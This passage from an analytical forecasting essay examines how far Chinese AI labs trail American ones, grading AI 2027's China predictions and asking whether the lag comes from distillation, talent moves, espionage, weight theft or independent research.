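Followers learn most openly from publications and new employees. In 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent. Such moves can transfer know-how without the theft of any documents. Publications carry methods in both directions. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it described how it had trained the model, and American companies could use that information. In the gap equation, methods flow only from leader to follower, so the leak rate that a forecaster infers from a steady lag is the net effect of both flows.

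Distillation has produced the most public accusations, including a joint warning from three US security agencies (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). It is also among the easiest routes to notice, because the queries go through the victim's own servers. A count of known cases would therefore reflect how visible each route is more than how much it contributes.

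### AI 2027's predictions about China

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that the top American companies were zero to two months apart instead of the predicted three to nine. They did not discuss China's position, and by early October AI Futures Project had posted no grading of 2026. The scenario makes three predictions about China for mid-2026.

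The prediction of a six-month lag has held up well. Estimates from spring and summer 2026 mostly fall between four and eight months, except the one from the Artificial Analysis index, which is less suitable for measuring general ability. But the scenario's figure could refer to OpenBrain's internal models, in which case the real lag in mid-2026 was probably longer than these estimates.

The prediction that China would centralise its research has no visible support so far. In AI Futures Project's scenario, the collective around DeepCent has almost half of China's AI compute by mid-2026, and over 80% of new chips go to the site at Tianwan. But in late November, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) still described "a rotating cast of dozens" of Chinese AI companies. A year earlier, CAISI had noted that a growing number of them were building models at the Chinese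 frontier. After Kimi K3, Moonshot reportedly told its investors that it planned to list in Hong Kong within six months, which suggests that it did not expect the state to absorb it soon.

Two things could soften this verdict. The scenario's companies begin by sharing only ideas, which outsiders might not notice. And Beijing centralises in response to AI progress, so if progress is slower, the decision should come later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events of mid-2026 would happen around March 2027 and the theft of Agent-2 around February 2028. (Those dates are probably too late, since the AI Futures Project has again come to think an intelligence explosion likely in 2027.)

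Chinese companies also share methods without a government order. Many publish the weights of their best models, often with papers that describe the training, so each can learn from the others. However, they have not pooled their chips, and DeepCent's compute in AI 2027, about half of OpenBrain's, depends on that pooling.

The prediction about China's compute seems too high. The scenario gives China about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, but Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. That estimate excludes chips rented abroad, which would have to more than double China's share for it to reach 12%.

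China has therefore kept to about the predicted lag with fewer chips than predicted, and without pooling them. The steady-gap formula gives a rough estimate of the extra leakage this requires. A single Chinese company in 2026 might have a tenth of the chips of a leading American one, since the AI Futures Project put DeepSeek at barely 1% of the world total and OpenAI at 5% to 10%. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a project with a tenth of the chips keeps 40% of its speed. To stay six months behind a leader with a pace of 1, such a project would need a leak rate of 1.2 per year, compared with about 0.5 if it had half the leader's chips, as in the scenario.

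A rate of 1.2 is close to the 1.3 in Gan's fuller model and fairly close to the 1.6 implied by the guesses about a halt. This agreement is encouraging, although all three numbers rely partly on guesses from the AI Futures Project. The measured lags range from four months, which requires a rate of 1.8, to eight months, which requires 0.9. Part of this "leakage" may come from other Chinese companies, because a company that falls behind Moonshot can study Kimi K3 as well as Fable 5.

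The other possibility is that chips matter less than the forecasters think. scaling01 points out that Google was behind the best Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, despite having perhaps 15% of the world's AI compute. Google uses many of its chips for other things, and that index is the one most favourable to China, but abundant compute evidently doesn't guarantee a leading model.

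### Why the lag alone cannot settle the question

Public releases don't show how far the leader has got. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview, or an early version of it, from February 24, 2026. Selected organisations got it on April 7, and the general public got the similarly capable Fable 5 on June 9. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, people at Anthropic had been using a clearly better model for nearly five months. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but scaling01 suspects that American ones spend longer on safety tests, which would add perhaps a month to the true lag.

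The delay also varies from model to model. A reader who commented on the February grading guessed that customers were getting the best coding models only about a month after the companies' own staff. Mythos Preview was in use inside Anthropic within two weeks of that post, but the public waited more than three months for anything comparable. A forecaster who adds a fixed correction for internal models will therefore sometimes be wrong by months.

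A steady lag also doesn't show that a follower is copying, because in the simple model independent research can produce the same lag. Anthropic says Chinese models are close behind because of talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation. Talent and the loopholes would speed up China's own research, and distillation is a form of leakage, so all three could keep the lag steady.

The compute explanation is just as hard to test with the lags alone. The earlier estimates suggest that if China's share of compute fell from 10% to 5% while the leading American project kept 20%, China's lag would grow by an extra two to three months over a year, provided nothing else made up the difference. CAISI's and AISI's estimates of the lag differed by more than that for models released within a few months of each other.

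### Observations that would separate the explanations

A halt by the leader would show most clearly whether a follower does its own research or copies, because a follower that does its own research would catch up much sooner. Until a leader halts, forecasters can look for smaller differences between the two kinds of follower.

The dates on which followers match particular models may be the most useful evidence. A follower that learns mainly from products can start when a model goes on sale, while one with spies inside the company can start when employees first use it. If Chinese models matched American ones the same number of months after public release, however long companies had held the American models back, products would be the likely route. If the delay was constant from first internal use instead, espionage or staff moves would be more likely. If it was constant from neither date,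 independent research would look like the better explanation. Mythos Preview is a useful case because its internal and public dates are so far apart, but seeing a pattern would take several such models.

scaling01 estimates that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview around March 7, 2027, if they stay on their trend, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. That would be 11 months after the model's limited release and more than 12 months after Anthropic's staff first had it. A match well before the end of 2026 would suggest that something had changed the trend.

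Comparing a model's performance across subjects gives weaker evidence. American companies put safeguards on their public models that limit help with hacking, and AISI and CAISI had to test the models with those safeguards switched off. A follower that learns by questioning the public models should therefore do worse at hacking than at web design, as Kimi K3 does. But Kimi K3 also does badly at hard mathematics, which the safeguards don't target, so Moonshot may have concentrated on other skills.

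Forecasters could learn more from the crackdown on distillation by comparing companies. Anthropic counted far fewer exchanges from DeepSeek than from MiniMax, so blocking access to Claude should slow MiniMax more, unless DeepSeek was relying on other American models. Tighter chip controls should slow both companies. If all Chinese companies fall back by about the same amount, chips are the more likely cause.

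Unlike all of these, a theft of weights should improve the thief's results in every subject at once, including those where the leader had never offered its best model to the public. The thief's model would share the odd mistakes of the leader's model as well as its strengths. If nothing else leaked, the thief would start falling behind again as the leader released newer models. Kimi K3's uneven results do not fit this pattern. But a careful thief might keep the copy for its own researchers. Outsiders would then see only that its next few models arrived sooner than its chips and published methods could explain.
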